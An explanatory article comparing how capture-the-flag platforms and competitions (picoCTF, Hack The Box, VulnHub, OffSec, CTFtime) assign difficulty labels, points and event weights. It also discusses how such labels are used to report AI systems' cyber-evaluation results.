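# Comparing difficulty labels across capture-the-flag platforms and competitions

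## What can a CTF difficulty label be measuring?

A capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, is a computer security competition in which players solve problems to recover a secret string, the flag. Players enter the flag on a scoring website, which awards points without a judge. DEF CON, a hacker conference in the United States, has hosted a well-known CTF since 1996, and events now run all year, online and in person. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a report for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, analysed a dataset of 879 public events.

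Organisers, players and, more recently, people who test AI systems attach difficulty labels such as "easy", "insane", "university-level", "expert" and "500 points" to CTF challenges and competitions. The same label can be based on one author's hunch in one place and on the results of a thousand teams in another.

### What players actually do

A very small example is "Mod 26", a 10-point challenge from picoCTF, a contest aimed at high school students. A solution posted on CTFtime, a website that keeps the calendar and world ranking of CTFs, takes a few lines. According to this solution, *picoCTF Mod 26 Write Up*, the player is given a line of gibberish and asked whether they know what ROT13 is. ROT13 is a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, wrapping round from Z to A. Applying it to the gibberish, which begins "cvpbPGS", gives "picoCTF" followed by the rest of the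 flag in curly brackets. An online decoder can do this instantly.

Other challenges need several steps. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024), a set of 40 CTF tasks for testing AI systems, gives the example of MOTP, a login page protected by one-time passwords. The player reads the page's source code and finds the username and password in one file. In another file, the player finds a comparison that accepts the wrong type of value as a valid one-time password, and sends such a value to get in.

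Both puzzles belong to the jeopardy format, by far the most common, in which teams work through a board of independent challenges, each worth points. Teams can attempt the challenges in almost any order and don't interfere with each other. In the attack-defence format, every team runs a copy of the same faulty services, breaks into the other teams' copies and repairs its own. A service in this format has no fixed difficulty, because it gets harder to break into as soon as its defenders patch a flaw. Janse van Rensburg and Baker warn that strong teams can make their servers almost impenetrable, and that weaker teams can go all day without a successful attack.

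In the remaining format, the player tries to take over a whole vulnerable machine, usually a simulated computer. The player usually gets in as an ordinary user and then gains full control ("privilege escalation"), so one label covers a chain of steps, and a player may get stuck at any of them. Not everyone divides the formats this way. Janse van Rensburg and Baker classify vulnerable machines as jeopardy because nobody defends them; CTFtime's *CTF WTF* lists jeopardy, attack-defence and mixed contests; *CTF for education* (2026) has four categories, including one for wargames. These boundaries are conventions, but a label can't mean the same thing on a static puzzle as on a service under live defence.

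### Challenges, events and people

People also apply difficulty words to single challenges, whole events and people, which leads to mix-ups. The organisers of BuckeyeCTF 2022, a contest run by students and alumni at Ohio State University, described it on its CTFtime (2022) page as beginner-friendly and geared towards university teams, but also promised "a wide range of difficulty". These descriptions are compatible because the first is about the event and the second is about its challenges.

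In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) describe a campus contest they ran with 17 new challenges, which they called university-level. By their own rough estimate, one or two of the challenges were close to picoCTF standard and two or three approached DEF CON standard. The event's label therefore described a typical challenge fairly well but was a poor guide to about a quarter of them.

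Labels on people work differently. A player's ranking summarizes results against whoever else entered, so a strong record may come from hard challenges or from weak opponents. Evaluators of AI systems complicate this by naming *tasks* after people, calling a task "expert" if it is thought to need an expert.

### Five sources of labels

Most labels on single challenges come from the author's judgement, and some authors publish their criteria. VulnHub, a site that distributes vulnerable machines, sets out five levels in *Defining Difficulty*. A machine is "very easy" if published attack code works on it unmodified, "medium" if the code needs some alteration and the attacker must chain a few flaws, and "hard" if no public attack code exists and the chain is long. The only criterion for "very hard" is "The Unknown". A "hard" machine can stop meeting the definition if somebody publishes attack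 code for it or finds a short cut the author never intended, and anyone can check whether this has happened. VulnHub notes that difficulty may change over time.

A "medium" label with no criteria behind it is a forecast of how players will fare, and it is wrong if they fare differently. Many organisers prefer not to make that forecast. OtterSec, a security firm that also makes contest software, describes difficulty ratings as optional and uncommon in *Challenge design*, its advice to organisers, because it considers difficulty subjective.

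Points often express the author's judgement of difficulty as a number. Tang and colleagues gave 300, 500 and 1,000 points for easy, medium and hard. But points don't have to reflect a judgement of difficulty. Figures in Rapid7's *Congrats to the winners of the 2021 Metasploit community CTF* (2021) show 18 challenges worth a combined 1,800 points, apparently 100 each, but 260 teams solved one of them and only 6 solved another. Under dynamic scoring, a challenge loses value as more teams solve it, so its points reflect the number of solves.

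Players' votes are a second source. CTFtime, for instance, holds a public vote on an event's future weight, the number for how much the event should count in the world ranking. Voters have an advantage over authors because they may have tried the challenges. But voting is voluntary, so a team that gave up on the first evening may never vote. A team that enjoyed the event may reward it for its quality rather than its difficulty. A voted label is wrong about difficulty if the players who didn't vote would have answered differently or if the voters were judging something else.

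A difficulty label can also reflect solve statistics, chiefly the solve rate (the share of some group that solved the challenge) and the first solve time (how long the fastest team took). These statistics are hard to fault as records of what happened, but people can make mistakes when inferring difficulty from them, starting with the choice of group. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes a contest on attacking AI systems in which 213 teams solved the easiest challenge, or 42.7% of all teams and 98.6% of active ones. Only 74 teams solved the final challenge, and an organiser could defend giving its solve rate as 14.7% of all teams, 34.1% of the 217 active teams, or about 44% of the 170 teams that opened it.

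First solve times have problems too. *Introducing SOLVE*, from Irregular, a company that tests the hacking ability of AI systems, describes them. Teams choose what to attempt first, often by points, and they sleep in different time zones. Some of the recorded time is spent waiting for a computer to finish a calculation after the thinking is over. A fast field also makes any challenge look easier than a slow one would. Still, the two statistics mostly agree. Across 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian contest, Irregular found that a straight line relating them (both on logarithmic scales) accounted for about 88% of the variation. However, this result comes from a single contest, where every challenge had the same field of competitors.

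A low solve rate can also mislead when a challenge is unclear rather than difficult, as when players can only guess what the author had in mind. OtterSec treats an unsolved challenge as a reason to revisit the design. The opposite error, reading a high solve rate as a sign that a challenge is easy, has become common in 2026. Debono (2026) argues in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that AI systems now solve most jeopardy challenges at the first attempt, so a scoreboard increasingly measures how much AI computation a team can pay for. If so, a high solve rate from 2026 doesn't measure the same thing as an equally high rate from 2020.

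Audience labels name the people a contest is meant for. Tang and colleagues give the usual levels: picoCTF for schools, CSAW (a long-running student contest) for universities, and DEF CON for experts. Such a label can correctly describe the intended audience and still be useless as a measure of difficulty. It would be wrong about difficulty only if the named audience mostly couldn't do the challenges or found them trivial. Each level also covers a very wide range of difficulty. Zhang and colleagues call all 40 of their tasks professional-level, and the first solve times run from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

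The last source is the experience a solver is thought to need. The UK government's AI Security Institute sorts its tasks this way, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* ties "apprentice" to less than a year of experience and "expert" to ten years or more. In principle, one could test an "expert" label by giving the task to people with one year of experience and people with ten. The label fails if the first group regularly solves the task or the second group doesn't. It could also fail because years of experience are a loose proxy for skill. In Tang and colleagues' campus contest, eight of the ten highest individual scorers had been to two or fewer CTFs before, although nearly all reported at least an intermediate knowledge of the subject. They had an AI assistant, which may have narrowed the differences between players, so this result is only a reason for caution about judging skill by experience.

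### Order without distance

Even when they are correct, the labels "easy", "medium" and "hard" form an ordinal scale, meaning that they give only an order. The term comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) used the hardness of minerals as the classic case. The hardness scale ranks the minerals, but the gaps between ranks may be of any size. Any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original. Temperature in Celsius, by contrast, is an interval scale. Its steps are equal, so a simple formula (multiply by one constant, add another) converts it to Fahrenheit.

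The difference matters when someone averages the labels, because which contest looks harder can depend on the numbers assigned to them. If contest A has two medium challenges and contest B has one easy and one hard, coding easy, medium and hard as 1, 2 and 3 gives both contests an average of 2. With the points that Tang and colleagues used (300, 500 and 1,000), B looks harder, averaging 650 against 500. With 100, 400 and 500, which keep the labels in the same order, A looks harder, averaging 400 against 300.

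People average difficulty labels anyway, or do something equivalent. To compare its own difficulty score with the DownUnderCTF authors' labels, Irregular set beginner to 1, easy to 2, medium to 3 and hard to 4 and fitted a straight line, which assumes that the step from beginner to easy is as big as the step from medium to hard. Stevens tolerated this kind of treatment because he thought it often led to fruitful results, with an error that grew as the steps became more unequal. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, a later paper by Velleman and Wilkinson, goes further and objects to sorting data by his types at all. That is a fair objection to rules for choosing statistics, but we still don't know how far apart "easy" and "medium" are.

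A challenge that takes four hours to solve takes twice as long as one that takes two, but the solve times don't show whether it is twice as difficult.

### Hard for whom?

Even the order of challenges by difficulty depends on who is solving them. A label such as "medium" has meaning only relative to a reference population, the group whose performance or judgement the label is based on.

In an invented example, two contests use the same web challenge on the same weekend, and both sets of organisers call a challenge hard if under 20% of teams solve it and easy if over 70% do. In the student contest, 12 of 150 teams (8%) solve it. In the professional contest, 34 of 40 (85%) do. The organisers therefore correctly label the same challenge hard in the student contest and easy in the professional one.

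A challenge labelled "hard" for students can be easy or hard for professionals, because the label doesn't show why the students failed. Suppose a second challenge is built on a corner of cryptography that few students or professionals have studied. Again 8% of the students solve it, but only 6 of the 40 professional teams (15%) do, so it is hard for both groups. Any table that converts student labels to professional ones will therefore mislabel one of the two challenges.

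Real groups of solvers can also disagree about which challenges are harder. At their campus contest, Tang and colleagues also ran twelve combinations of AI model and software on the same challenges. Human teams solved a cryptography challenge more often than a logic challenge (51% versus 44%), while the AI entrants solved the logic challenge more often (about 92% versus 75%). The AI difference is only two entrants out of twelve, so the result illustrates that the order can reverse but is weak evidence of how often it does.

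Codeforces, a competitive programming site, rates problems and participants on the same scale. According to *HoarePrompt* (2025), a problem rated *x* is one that participants rated *x* have a 50% chance of solving when they first see it. Ratings run from 800 to 3500. A rating of 1200 therefore specifies how hard a problem is for the people who compete on Codeforces.

### Why people want conversions

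The most modest reason to compare difficulty labels is to help people choose practice challenges. Someone who can solve picoCTF's medium challenges and wants to move to Hack The Box, a commercial training platform, would like to know which of its labels to start from, though a wrong guess only wastes an evening.

What a difficulty label measures matters more when the label is evidence about a person. CTFd's *What is Capture The Flag?* mentions that some companies recruit through CTFs. An employer comparing a candidate who has twenty "hard" solves on one platform with a candidate who placed well at a university event has to weigh one result against the other, even if only by instinct.

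AI evaluation has made this question pressing because its results are reported by difficulty label. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the OpenAI model solved 86 of 226 challenges, grouped by predicted difficulty from easy to elite, and none of the elite ones. The institute's tasks are CTF challenges, while Irregular used current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. The labels alone don't show whether "elite" begins where "expert" ends or partway through it. Researchers who need to compare difficulty use whatever common number exists. *CTFusion* (2026), for example, uses average CTFtime weights (31.64 for one set of contests, 39.64 for another) to argue that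 two collections of AI test challenges are broadly similar in difficulty, but those weights apply to whole events, and the AI systems were attempting single challenges.

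## How do picoCTF and Hack The Box decide what is easy or hard?

picoCTF and Hack The Box both call challenges easy, medium and hard, but they start from different places. The people who built picoCTF began with school students and tried to predict what those students could solve. Hack The Box gives the people who build its machines a set of guidelines about how many steps an attack should take and of what kind.

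### Who picoCTF is for

Students and staff at Carnegie Mellon University started picoCTF in 2013 as a contest for American middle and high school students. According to its page, the March 2026 contest was open to middle school, high school and college students and anyone else aged 13 or older, although the listed cash prizes were for students at US schools. On 8 May 2026, CyLab Security Academy (2026) announced that picoctf.org had become the CyLab Security Academy, a year-round teaching site named after the university's security institute. Players kept their accounts and progress, and the site will still run an annual flagship contest for US middle and high school students, according to its *Competitors* page.

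Anyone can enter picoCTF, so a solve rate for all participants includes people other than the students the organisers had in mind. In 2018, only about half of the participants (13,596 of 27,221) were eligible for prizes, according to *pico-Boo!* by Owens, Fulton and colleagues.

From the beginning, the contest also included problems far too hard for most of its players. The first edition had 57 challenges in four levels, according to Chapman and Brumley (2013) in *picoCTF*. The organisers aimed the first level at students who had never programmed, the second at students with some introductory programming, and the third at those taking Advanced Placement computer science, a college-level course in American high schools. The fourth ranged from difficult challenges to ones as hard as those in professional CTFs. Of the 1,938 teams that solved anything, 1,541 completed the first level, 1,297 the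 second, 930 the third and only three the fourth.

The organisers gave each challenge between 20 and 200 points based on how hard they expected it to be. Chapman and Brumley compared the points with the number of teams that solved each challenge and found a correlation of −0.8, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. They took this as a sign that the organisers' predictions were accurate.

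It is a good result for a first contest, but the design of the game probably helped. Teams had to complete one level to open the next, so fewer teams saw the later challenges, and fewer would have solved them even if they had been no harder. For example, 216 teams solved Overflow 1, a fourth-level challenge. That is 11% of the teams that solved at least one challenge, but 23% of the 930 that had completed the third level.

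Challenges within a level varied widely in difficulty. In the third level, 1,146 teams solved a challenge about reading compiled Java code, but only 228 solved one about RSA, a widely used encryption method. A student who had "reached level 3" might have been able to solve the Java challenge but not the RSA one.

The organisers had little chance to test the upper levels on students in advance. Their two testing sessions at local high schools covered only the first level. In response to those sessions, they added hints and made the difficulty rise more gradually. They returned to that problem five years later.

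### The ramps of 2018

After the 2017 picoCTF contest, the organisers noticed that participation fell sharply once students had finished the first few introductory problems. They suspected that the next problems were too big a jump. For 2018 they raised the number of problems from 71 to 108 and arranged many of them in "ramps", series in which each problem adds a little to the one before.

Owens and colleagues use the Buffer Overflow series as their main example. A buffer overflow happens when a program accepts more data than it has set aside room for, and the excess spills into neighbouring memory. In Buffer Overflow 0, the player only has to cause a spill, which makes the program crash and print the flag. In Buffer Overflow 1, the player uses the spill to make the program run a function it would never otherwise call. In Buffer Overflow 2, the player must also supply that function with the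 right inputs, which takes a better understanding of how the program lays out its memory. In Buffer Overflow 3, the program checks a small guard value for signs of tampering, as a defence. Players who finish the series can move on to harder problems in the same category.

A similar ramp taught students to read assembly language, the low-level instructions that a processor runs. It began with how a function receives its inputs and moved on to if-statements, loops and the order in which a computer stores bytes. The last problem split the flag into 43 parts, so solving it by hand was so tedious that all but the most patient players had to find a tool.

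Two developers on picoCTF's education team wrote most of the 108 problems, especially the easier ones in the ramps. Members of Carnegie Mellon's own CTF team, the Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), concentrated on some of the more novel and difficult problems. PPP had by then won the DEF CON CTF more often than any other team. "High school" therefore describes picoCTF's audience, not the difficulty of its hardest problems, which may have been written by some of the best CTF players in the world. The strongest students were not far behind those players. In 2013, picoCTF's top two teams planned to join forces and enter the qualifying round for DEF CON.

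The redesign seems to have kept students going for longer. Owens and colleagues measured engagement as the percentage of students still in the contest at each percentage of problems solved. Students got further in 2018 than in 2017, and the difference was statistically significant on Mood's median test, which compares the medians of two groups (p < 0.046).

That p-value is only just under the customary threshold of 0.05. A more serious flaw in the measure is that adding easy problems can raise the percentage a student solves even if the student is no better and no more persistent. A student who could solve only the 20 easiest of the 71 problems in 2017 would have solved 28%. If the same student could also solve 20 of the 37 problems added in 2018, the percentage would rise to 37% (40 of 108). Owens and colleagues treat the larger number of problems as making their result more convincing,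 but that follows only if the added problems were about as hard as the old ones, and many were deliberately easier.

The organisers also introduced virtual classrooms in 2018, with private scoreboards that teachers could follow. Students in classrooms outperformed the others, so the classrooms may explain some of the improvement. Even so, more students spent their time on problems they could solve, which was much of what the organisers wanted.

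Because of the redesign, a comparison of difficulty labels can't treat picoCTF problems from different years as equivalent. A typical problem from 2018 was probably easier than one from 2017, though the hardest ones may have been just as hard.

### Labels and points in the practice library

Old contest problems go into a practice library, which picoCTF called the picoGym. The library now has more than 490 challenges according to CyLab Security Academy's *Learners* page, or more than 500 according to the academy's front page. Each is labeled easy, medium or hard. In September 2024, a player counted 63 easy challenges (19%), 194 medium (59%) and 72 hard (22%) (hedeenza, 2024, *picoCTF Challenge Count*). The library has grown by about half since then, so the proportions may have changed.

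So many challenges are labeled "medium" that they probably vary widely in difficulty. None of the academy's pages for learners, teachers and competitors defines the three labels, so players can't use them to check what separates a medium challenge from a hard one, whereas VulnHub's users can look this up.

Points distinguish more levels of difficulty than the labels do, but the two don't always agree. *CTF for education* says challenges in the picoGym are worth 10 to 500 points, depending on difficulty. CTFtime's task list for one picoCTF contest shows 70 points each for Mini RSA, a cryptography challenge, and Cache Me Outside, a challenge about a program's memory, but the picoGym labels Mini RSA medium and Cache Me Outside hard. A third challenge from the same contest, about searching through recorded network traffic, was worth 100 points but is labeled medium, so it ranks as harder than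 Cache Me Outside by points and easier by label.

The organisers may have chosen the labels after seeing how players did, or judged each challenge against others in its category. Either way, a points value from an old contest can't be used as a difficulty label.

Teachers who use the academy can run a short contest called a scrimmage, which converts labels to points much more simply. An easy challenge is worth 1 point, a medium one 2 and a hard one 3, according to CyLab Security Academy's *Educators* page. In the contest on CTFtime's list, the web challenge Bithug was worth 500 points, fifty times as many as Ancient History, which was worth 10. The scrimmage points keep the order of the labels, but the equal steps between them are only a convenience for lessons.

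### How a Hack The Box machine gets its label

Hack The Box has four levels for its machines: Easy, Medium, Hard and Insane. Its challenges, which are smaller exercises in particular techniques, also have a Very Easy level. An introductory section called Starting Point had 28 Very Easy machines in 2024. The company releases a new machine every week and retires an old one.

A Hack The Box machine's difficulty label starts with the level its creator aims for. The creator is usually a community member, not an employee. *Building your first HTB Machine* (Wright, 2023) sets out the company's guidelines for creators. Wright, a content engineer at the company, had built more than ten machines.

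| Level | Usual number of steps | What the steps involve |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2–3 | Published attack code that works without changes; only the most basic scripting; no binary exploitation |
| Medium | About 3 | Custom but straightforward attacks; a clear path; simple scripts |
| Hard | 3–5 | Custom attacks that chain different flaws; complex concepts; more searching for information |
| Insane | 5 or more, or 3 very hard ones | Any kind of attack; false trails allowed if they serve a purpose |

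A machine with three steps could belong to any of the four levels, so the number of steps is little help in rating a machine without a judgement of how hard each step is. The top level, Insane, depends entirely on that judgement, since a three-step machine qualifies if its steps are "really hard".

Binary exploitation means attacking a compiled program, often through its handling of memory, as in picoCTF's Buffer Overflow series. Hack The Box's guidelines keep it out of Easy machines, but a picoCTF student can meet it in the first problem of a beginners' series that gets gradually harder. The title of Buffer Overflow 1 gives the player the type of flaw, and the preceding problem has introduced it. On a Hack The Box machine, the player has to find which running program has a flaw, and getting in is usually only the first part of the job. The rule against binary exploitation on Easy machines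 therefore doesn't mean that Buffer Overflow 1 is harder than one of them.

Hack The Box vets submissions in two stages. A release committee reads the creator's written solution and looks for interesting techniques and realism. The content team then tests the machine to make sure it works, matches the written solution and is fun to play. The company doesn't list difficulty among either group's checks. Wright says the company does help creators judge difficulty, but warns that the rating won't always be accurate.

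Hack The Box has quoted creators payments of $200 to $250 for an Easy machine and $800 to $1,000 for an Insane one. Wright adds that a machine submitted as Easy may get bad reviews if it belongs near the top of Medium or in Hard, and that a creator's quality bonus depends on the reviews. Both the payments and the bonus give creators a reason not to set the label too low, but players still complain that Easy machines are too hard.

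In *When "Easy" isn't easy*, a post on the Hack The Box blog, 0xdf (2024) acknowledges that reviewers often say an Easy machine wasn't easy for them. 0xdf replies that "easy" only has meaning relative to a baseline. A machine that an experienced penetration tester (somebody whose job is to break into systems with permission) finds easy may be very hard for a student who has just started. 0xdf compares the machines to marathons. Runners call some courses easy because they are flat or cool, but most people couldn't finish even an easy marathon, and nobody expects to without training.

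This is a reasonable defence of the label, but 0xdf never says exactly whose baseline Hack The Box uses. The best clue is a remark that the weekly releases provide a competitive event for many of the best hackers in the world. If the baseline is people who already hack regularly, a beginner getting stuck on an Easy machine for a weekend doesn't show that the label is wrong, though an experienced player getting stuck would be better evidence.

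Players also solve machines under different conditions. The site has no public solutions to a machine while it is active. Once the company retires it, subscribers can read a full solution, and almost all retired Easy and Medium machines offer Guided Mode, a series of questions that leads the player along the intended path. A player's count of Easy solves therefore doesn't show how many they completed without help.

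Hack The Box calculates a player's rank from the share of active content they have completed, counting full control of a machine as 1, ordinary user access as a half and a challenge as a tenth. The formula doesn't include the difficulty label, so an Easy machine counts as much towards the next rank as an Insane one. Points rise with difficulty, but players lose the points for a machine when the company retires it, so a high score partly reflects recent activity.

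### When users disagree with the label

Hack The Box also collects difficulty ratings from its users. The *hackthebox.challenge* documentation for PyHackTheBox, an unofficial tool for reading the site's data, lists separate fields for a challenge's official difficulty and its average difficulty rating from users. Players who submit a flag through the tool must also rate the challenge's difficulty from 10 to 100, in steps of ten.

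Asking at that moment presumably excludes people who gave up, since they have no flag to submit. Those who vote have just found the answer, and a puzzle can look much easier once someone knows how it works. The voters also differ from level to level. If mostly strong players finish Insane challenges, a 60 on an Insane challenge means strong players found it fairly hard, while a 60 on an Easy one may largely reflect beginners' opinions.

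Some players nonetheless find the average user ratings more useful than the official labels. When a website update removed the option to sort retired machines by user-rated difficulty, Rovithis asked for it back in *Restore User-Rated Difficulty Sorting for Machines*. Rovithis explained that the option helped players find a good starting point within a difficulty level and avoid machines that were harder or easier than their official labels suggested.

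Players disagreed about the machine Horizontall, which Hack The Box labels Easy. In the *Official Horizontall Discussion*, one player argued that it should be Medium because it was too hard for beginners, and that machines in general were getting harder, so that "easy" now felt like hard. Another player enjoyed it and thought the middle part was fine for anyone who followed the published flaws. Even this player had lost three hours at the start by using the wrong word list, a file of common names that a program tries in turn to find hidden pages. Both accounts can be accurate, because losing three hours is an annoyance to someone who knows that the list is the likely problem, but a beginner may not even suspect it.

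Players have made the same complaint about other machines. One machine was worth 20 points, like other Easy machines, and had an average user rating of 5 out of 10, with many votes for "easy". But one player needed nearly two days for the first part and advised newcomers to stay away. Another player was so frustrated by an Easy label that they asked the company to adopt measurable criteria, such as the average time people take to gain full control. Machines that are easier than their labels seem to attract less attention, though a player who got into an Insane machine more quickly than expected was told that it should perhaps have been Hard.

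A few forum posts can't show how common mislabelling is, because people who agree with a label have little reason to write about it. Users' average difficulty ratings would be better evidence, but an average of 5 out of 10 doesn't contradict an Easy label unless somebody has decided which averages count as easy. An Easy machine with a higher average than many Medium ones would count against the labels, provided that similar players had rated them all.

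### Technique, votes and titles

VulnHub ties its difficulty levels to techniques, as Hack The Box's guidelines do, but in more detail. Its lists are cumulative, so Easy machines may use anything on the Very Easy list as well as techniques such as recovering passwords from their scrambled form. Medium adds cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page that other people visit, and Hard adds encryption and operating systems with extra defences switched on. VulnHub presents the scheme as its own opinion.

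VulnHub and Hack The Box rate the same work differently. An attack that needs only published code, run without changes, is Very Easy by VulnHub's criteria and Easy by Hack The Box's. If the code needs a small repair, VulnHub would call the attack Medium. Hack The Box's written guidelines seem to rule out such repairs on Easy machines, but Wright mentions that Easy machines give players a chance to debug and revise published code where necessary. The same machine could therefore be correctly labeled Medium on VulnHub and Easy on Hack The Box.

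OffSec, a security training and certification company, used to set a lab's difficulty label when it created the lab. It now displays a Community Rating, based on how difficult learners found the lab on a scale of one to five stars. OffSec takes a weighted average of their ratings, rounds it to the nearest star and converts it into a label. One star becomes Fundamental, two Intermediate, three or four Advanced, and five Insane.

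This has the advantage of an explicit rule, but the labels cover very unequal parts of the scale. Every average from 2.5 to just under 4.5 becomes Advanced, which is half the range from one star to five. Labs averaging 2.6 and 4.4 therefore get the same label, while labs averaging 2.4 and 2.6 get different ones. Insane is hard to reach. If four of ten voters give a lab five stars and the other six give it four, the average (with equal weights) is 4.4 and the lab is labeled Advanced.

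OffSec also lets people vote before they finish, and counts those votes the same as votes from people who have finished. The early votes include those of learners who got stuck and left, which OffSec would miss if it collected ratings only on completion, but they also include first impressions from people who have barely started. OffSec records the two kinds of vote separately, so it could check how much they differ. The label can change as votes come in, so a lab listed as Intermediate when a learner completed it may later be listed as Advanced.

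Some difficulty labels sound like descriptions of people but describe only the challenges. *Challenge Difficulty Levels*, from the certification company EC-Council, labels CTF challenges Apprentice, Journeyman, Master and Grandmaster, which correspond to Very Easy, Easy, Medium and Hard. A "Master" challenge is therefore of medium difficulty, and solving one doesn't show that someone is a master. The AI Security Institute's "apprentice", by contrast, does refer to a person's experience.

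The table lists who sets each of these labels and on what basis.

| Label | Who sets it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| picoCTF points, 2013 contest (20–200) | Organisers | Predicted difficulty for middle and high school students |
| picoCTF library (easy, medium, hard) | The platform | A judgement of difficulty without published definitions on its introductory pages |
| Hack The Box official machine label (Easy to Insane) | Creator, with guidance and vetting from the company | Number and kind of steps, relative to an unstated baseline |
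| Hack The Box user rating (10–100) | Players submitting a flag | Average opinion, probably without those who gave up |
| VulnHub (Very Easy to Very Hard) | VulnHub's published criteria | Techniques required and length of the chain |
| OffSec Community Rating (Fundamental to Insane) | Learners, before or after finishing | Weighted average of votes, rounded and converted by a fixed rule |
| EC-Council (Apprentice to Grandmaster) | The platform | A level from Very Easy to Hard, under another name |

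## What does a CTFtime event weight measure?

A CTFtime event weight determines how many rating points an event offers towards the site's world ranking of teams. Organisers run their contests elsewhere, list them on CTFtime and upload the scoreboards afterwards, and the site converts each team's result into rating points. According to CTFtime, the weight depends on the event's tasks and "organization level", on the teams taking part, or on a public vote. Difficulty could affect the weight through any of these, but it is not explicitly part of the definition.

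### How a result becomes rating points

The formula that CTFtime has used since 2017 comes down to this for almost every team:

rating points = weight × (team's points ÷ winner's points + 1 ÷ team's place)

The points come from the contest's own scoreboard, and the place is the team's final position. The winner gets 1 from each fraction, and so always earns twice the weight. Halving the winner's rating points therefore gives the weight of a past event.

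At Bearcat CTF 2026, a student-run contest in Cincinnati, the winners scored 4,415 points and CTFtime gave them 47.78 rating points, so the event's weight was half that, 23.89. The runners-up scored 3,923 points, or 0.8886 of the winning score, and second place added 0.5. Multiplying the sum, 1.3886, by 23.89 gives 33.17, which matches their published rating points.

A team's place affects its rating points most near the top of the ranking. On CTFtime's *BSidesSF CTF 2026* page, sixteen teams tied on 6,244 points in a contest with a weight of 25. The team in first place earned 50 rating points, the second 37.5 and the sixteenth 26.56.

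CTFtime's list of variables also includes the number of teams that scored. This number seems to affect only the last-place team, which gets half of what the formula above would give it. At BSidesSF, the last two teams had 100 points each, but one earned 0.437 rating points and the other 0.218. Users commenting on the formula in 2014 remembered a divisor of 1 + (place ÷ number of teams) and thought CTFtime had dropped it. The halving suggests that the divisor is still there, but that the site's software rounds place ÷ number of teams down to a whole number. With 688 teams, 687 ÷ 688 becomes 0 for the second-to-last team, so its divisor is 1, while 688 ÷ 688 is 1 for the last team, so its divisor is 2. The last team loses almost nothing at a large event, but at the 2025 DEF CON finals, which had 12 teams, it earned 18 rating points instead of 36.

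Only a team's ten best results count towards its rating for the year, so ambitious teams look for events with high weights. The US university team b01lers lists its ten best in *b01lers 2025 wrapped*. It earned 60.4 rating points for finishing 32nd at UTCTF, more than the 53.9 it earned for finishing 7th at corCTF. It earned 100 for winning BuckeyeCTF, described earlier as beginner-friendly, so that event had a weight of 50.

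### Who votes, and how high they can go

Either CTFtime's administrators set an event's weight or teams vote on it. Voting opens when the event starts and closes a week after it ends. According to CTFtime, members of any team that scored in the event or ranked in the previous year's top 50 can vote. Since 2021, a team must have taken part in at least two events, and a voter must have joined the team before the event began. These conditions make it harder to create accounts just to vote. Each team has one vote, which is the average of its members' choices.

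The organisers and the winning team can't vote on an event's weight. CTFtime gives no reason, but both benefit from a high weight. The winners receive rating points equal to twice the weight, and organisers also receive rating points for their own events. The ten best results for b01lers add up to about 472 points, but its rating for the year was 531, so the other 59 apparently came from hosting a contest.

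The ban doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the runners-up can vote and benefit from a high weight, since they may collect up to one and a half times its value. A team that did badly benefits from a low weight, which limits how far its rivals pull ahead. These incentives are strongest at a new event, where the vote sets the weight for the event that has just finished. An established event uses the weight carried over from its previous edition, and the new vote sets its future weight.

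CTFtime also limits how high the vote can go. The limit for a first-time event is 25. After that, it is the previous year's weight multiplied by 1.5, or by 2 for an attack-defence event. If every voter chose the maximum every year, the weights would rise like this:

| Edition | Highest weight, jeopardy | Highest weight, attack-defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 25 | 25 |
| 2nd | 25 | 25 |
| 3rd | 25 × 1.5 = 37.5 | 25 × 2 = 50 |
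| 4th | 37.5 × 1.5 = 56.25 | 50 × 2 = 100 |
| 5th | 56.25 × 1.5 = 84.38 | 100, if that is the cap |
| 6th | 100, if that is the cap | 100, if that is the cap |

The second edition gains nothing because it uses the weight from the first. The guide for organisers that comes with rCTF, OtterSec's contest software, says that an event can earn a higher weight the more editions it has run.

CTFtime's rules don't mention an overall cap, and multiplication alone would take a jeopardy event to 126.56 in its sixth edition. In practice, CTFtime seems to cap weights at 100. It gave both the 2025 DEF CON finals and the 2026 DiceCTF qualifying round a weight of exactly 100, and it gave Google's 2023 contest 99.74.

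The limits don't always work as described. An event with a weight below 25 is supposed to have a limit of 25, but in October 2024 CTFtime let voters give one event up to 33.675. That is 1.5 times 22.45, so CTFtime had apparently applied the usual multiplication to an event that should have been exempt.

### Does a heavier event have harder challenges?

Many players treat the weight as a measure of difficulty. In *The Ultimate Guide to Upcoming CTFs*, written for the security company Snyk, Thoemmes says that events with higher weights are usually more challenging. *CTFusion* relied on the same idea when it compared average weights.

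Two votes from late 2024 show how badly weight can fail as a measure of difficulty. In December, players described one event as "hard af", "hard pwn" (pwn is the category of attacks on compiled programs) and "hard". Its weight was capped at 25, evidently because the event was new, and stood at 23.45 on CTFtime while the vote was still open. In November, the vote for an established event ended at 75.78. One voter praised its "Beginners to Expert" challenges, and another said it was good for beginners too.

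The established event's weight was more than three times the new event's, although voters gave the new event 94% of its maximum and the established event 96% of its maximum of 78.645. Nearly all of the difference came from these limits, which depend on the events' histories. A year later, players called another event "really hard", and CTFtime showed its weight as 25 out of 25. At that limit, voters could not distinguish it from an easier event that they liked just as much.

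Some voters do judge difficulty. Two players gave the October 2024 event 20 out of a possible 33 because they found it too easy. In a 2019 vote on CTFtime, a player argued that an entry-level contest should never have a weight above 30, however useful it was to newcomers. Many of the top votes for SekaiCTF in 2025 had comments such as "tough" and "difficult, but high quality".

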